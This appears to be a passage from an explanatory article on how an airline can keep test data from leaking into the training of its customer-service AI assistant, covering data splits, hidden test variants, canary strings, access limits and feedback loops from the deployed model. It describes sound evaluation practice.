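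Leakage doesn't require training. Suppose an engineer adds an instruction to the assistant: "If the refund tool returns 'service unavailable', say that the refund has not gone through." The refund item now passes, but the assistant may still make a false promise after a timeout. Repeated testing on the same items can also cause leakage unintentionally, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists this alongside shared sources and near-duplicates. If an engineer tries 20 equally good sets of instructions, and chance moves each score by about one point, the highest-scoring set will look almost two points better than it is.

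Near-duplicates are common in production traffic. If the airline randomly assigns 80% of conversations to training and 20% to testing, about 48 of the 60 conversations from the payment outage will go to training and 12 to testing. The outage conversations in the test set will then have dozens of close copies in the training data, even though no conversation is in both sets.

### Defences against leakage

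Splitting by user keeps all of a customer's conversations on one side of the train/test split. The airline could use account numbers to permanently assign 10% of customers to testing, and never train on their messages. But about 54 of the 60 customers affected by the outage would still be in the training group.

If the airline trains on conversations up to 30 June and tests on later ones, the whole outage falls on one side of the split. But the next round of training will include July, so those test items will end up in the training data unless their customers belong to the permanent test group. Using both splits is safer than using either alone, but neither prevents leakage when the payment service fails in the same way again in August, or when one customer has two accounts.

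Held-back variants show whether a fix works beyond the item that prompted it. The airline can randomly divide the 36 variants of the refund test, show half to the engineers and keep the rest hidden. If the repaired assistant passes 95% of the visible variants and 70% of the hidden ones, the engineers have probably tuned it to the visible ones. With only 18 variants in each half, a small gap could easily be chance. The hidden half becomes less useful each time the team acts on its results, so the airline has to replace it occasionally.

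Similarity checks search the training data for copies of test items. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests flagging items whose wording overlaps heavily with the training text. Rewording the items defeats this check. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model reached GPT-4's level on a benchmark after training on rephrased test items. Embeddings can catch more paraphrases, but they also match unrelated, ordinary refund requests. An airline that buys its model can't search the provider's training data.

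The guide also recommends canary strings, which are unique random sequences that developers insert into test items. If a model can complete the sequence, the item has leaked, but failing to complete it doesn't rule out a leak, because someone may have removed or rewritten the canary first. The airline should keep the canary in the stored file but out of the text the model receives during a test, because a strange code in a customer's message could reveal that the conversation is artificial.

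Restricting access limits how many people and programs can copy the test items or tune a model to them. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on medical images, recommends keeping part of a benchmark private, running models on an isolated server and limiting how often developers can submit them. But engineers need to read failed conversations to understand them. The airline can therefore open its regression tests to everyone who works on the assistant and let only a small team see the representative sample and the hidden variants.

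Test runs can also leak into training data through the airline's own records. If the candidate's replays are stored in the same database as real conversations, a later training job may collect them as ordinary traffic. The airline should mark test traffic and exclude it from training. If it buys its model, it should also check whether the contract lets the provider train on the messages the airline sends.

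### How the deployed model shapes its successor's tests

What customers write depends partly on the assistant they are using, so conversations collected with the current assistant carry its influence into the tests for its replacement. For example, if the current assistant always asks for a booking number first, many customers' second messages will contain only a number, even if the replacement would have found the booking itself.

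Over a longer period, customers learn what the assistant can't do. If it refuses every request to rebook a flight, they may phone instead, and rebooking could fall from 8% of conversations to 1%. A new representative sample will contain few such requests, but its Jensen-Shannon divergence from traffic will be close to zero because they are rare in both. If the next assistant can rebook flights, customers will return with requests that the airline has barely tested.

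Training on logs strengthens this effect. Wang and colleagues warn that logs from an earlier or different model may not match the behaviour of the model being trained. If the airline trains each assistant on its predecessor's conversations and tests it on more of them, the airline may keep improving how its assistants handle the requests customers still make without ever learning about the ones they have given up on.

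The airline can weaken the loop by including more prefixes that end at the customer's first message, because the old assistant hasn't replied at that point. Past experience may still influence what the customer asks. The airline can also collect requests from phone calls and emails to staff, where customers are more likely to bring problems that the assistant doesn't handle.

A controlled trial gives more direct evidence. The airline could let 2% of customers use a different assistant for several weeks, then add a random sample of their conversations to the suite. Cursor has run live experiments on its own product, such as removing a search tool from its agent to find out where the tool mattered most. Jain says such checks on live traffic also catch changes that score well with a grader but feel worse to developers. A trial carries some risk to the airline's customers, so the trial assistant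 should first pass the regression tests and start without permission to issue refunds.
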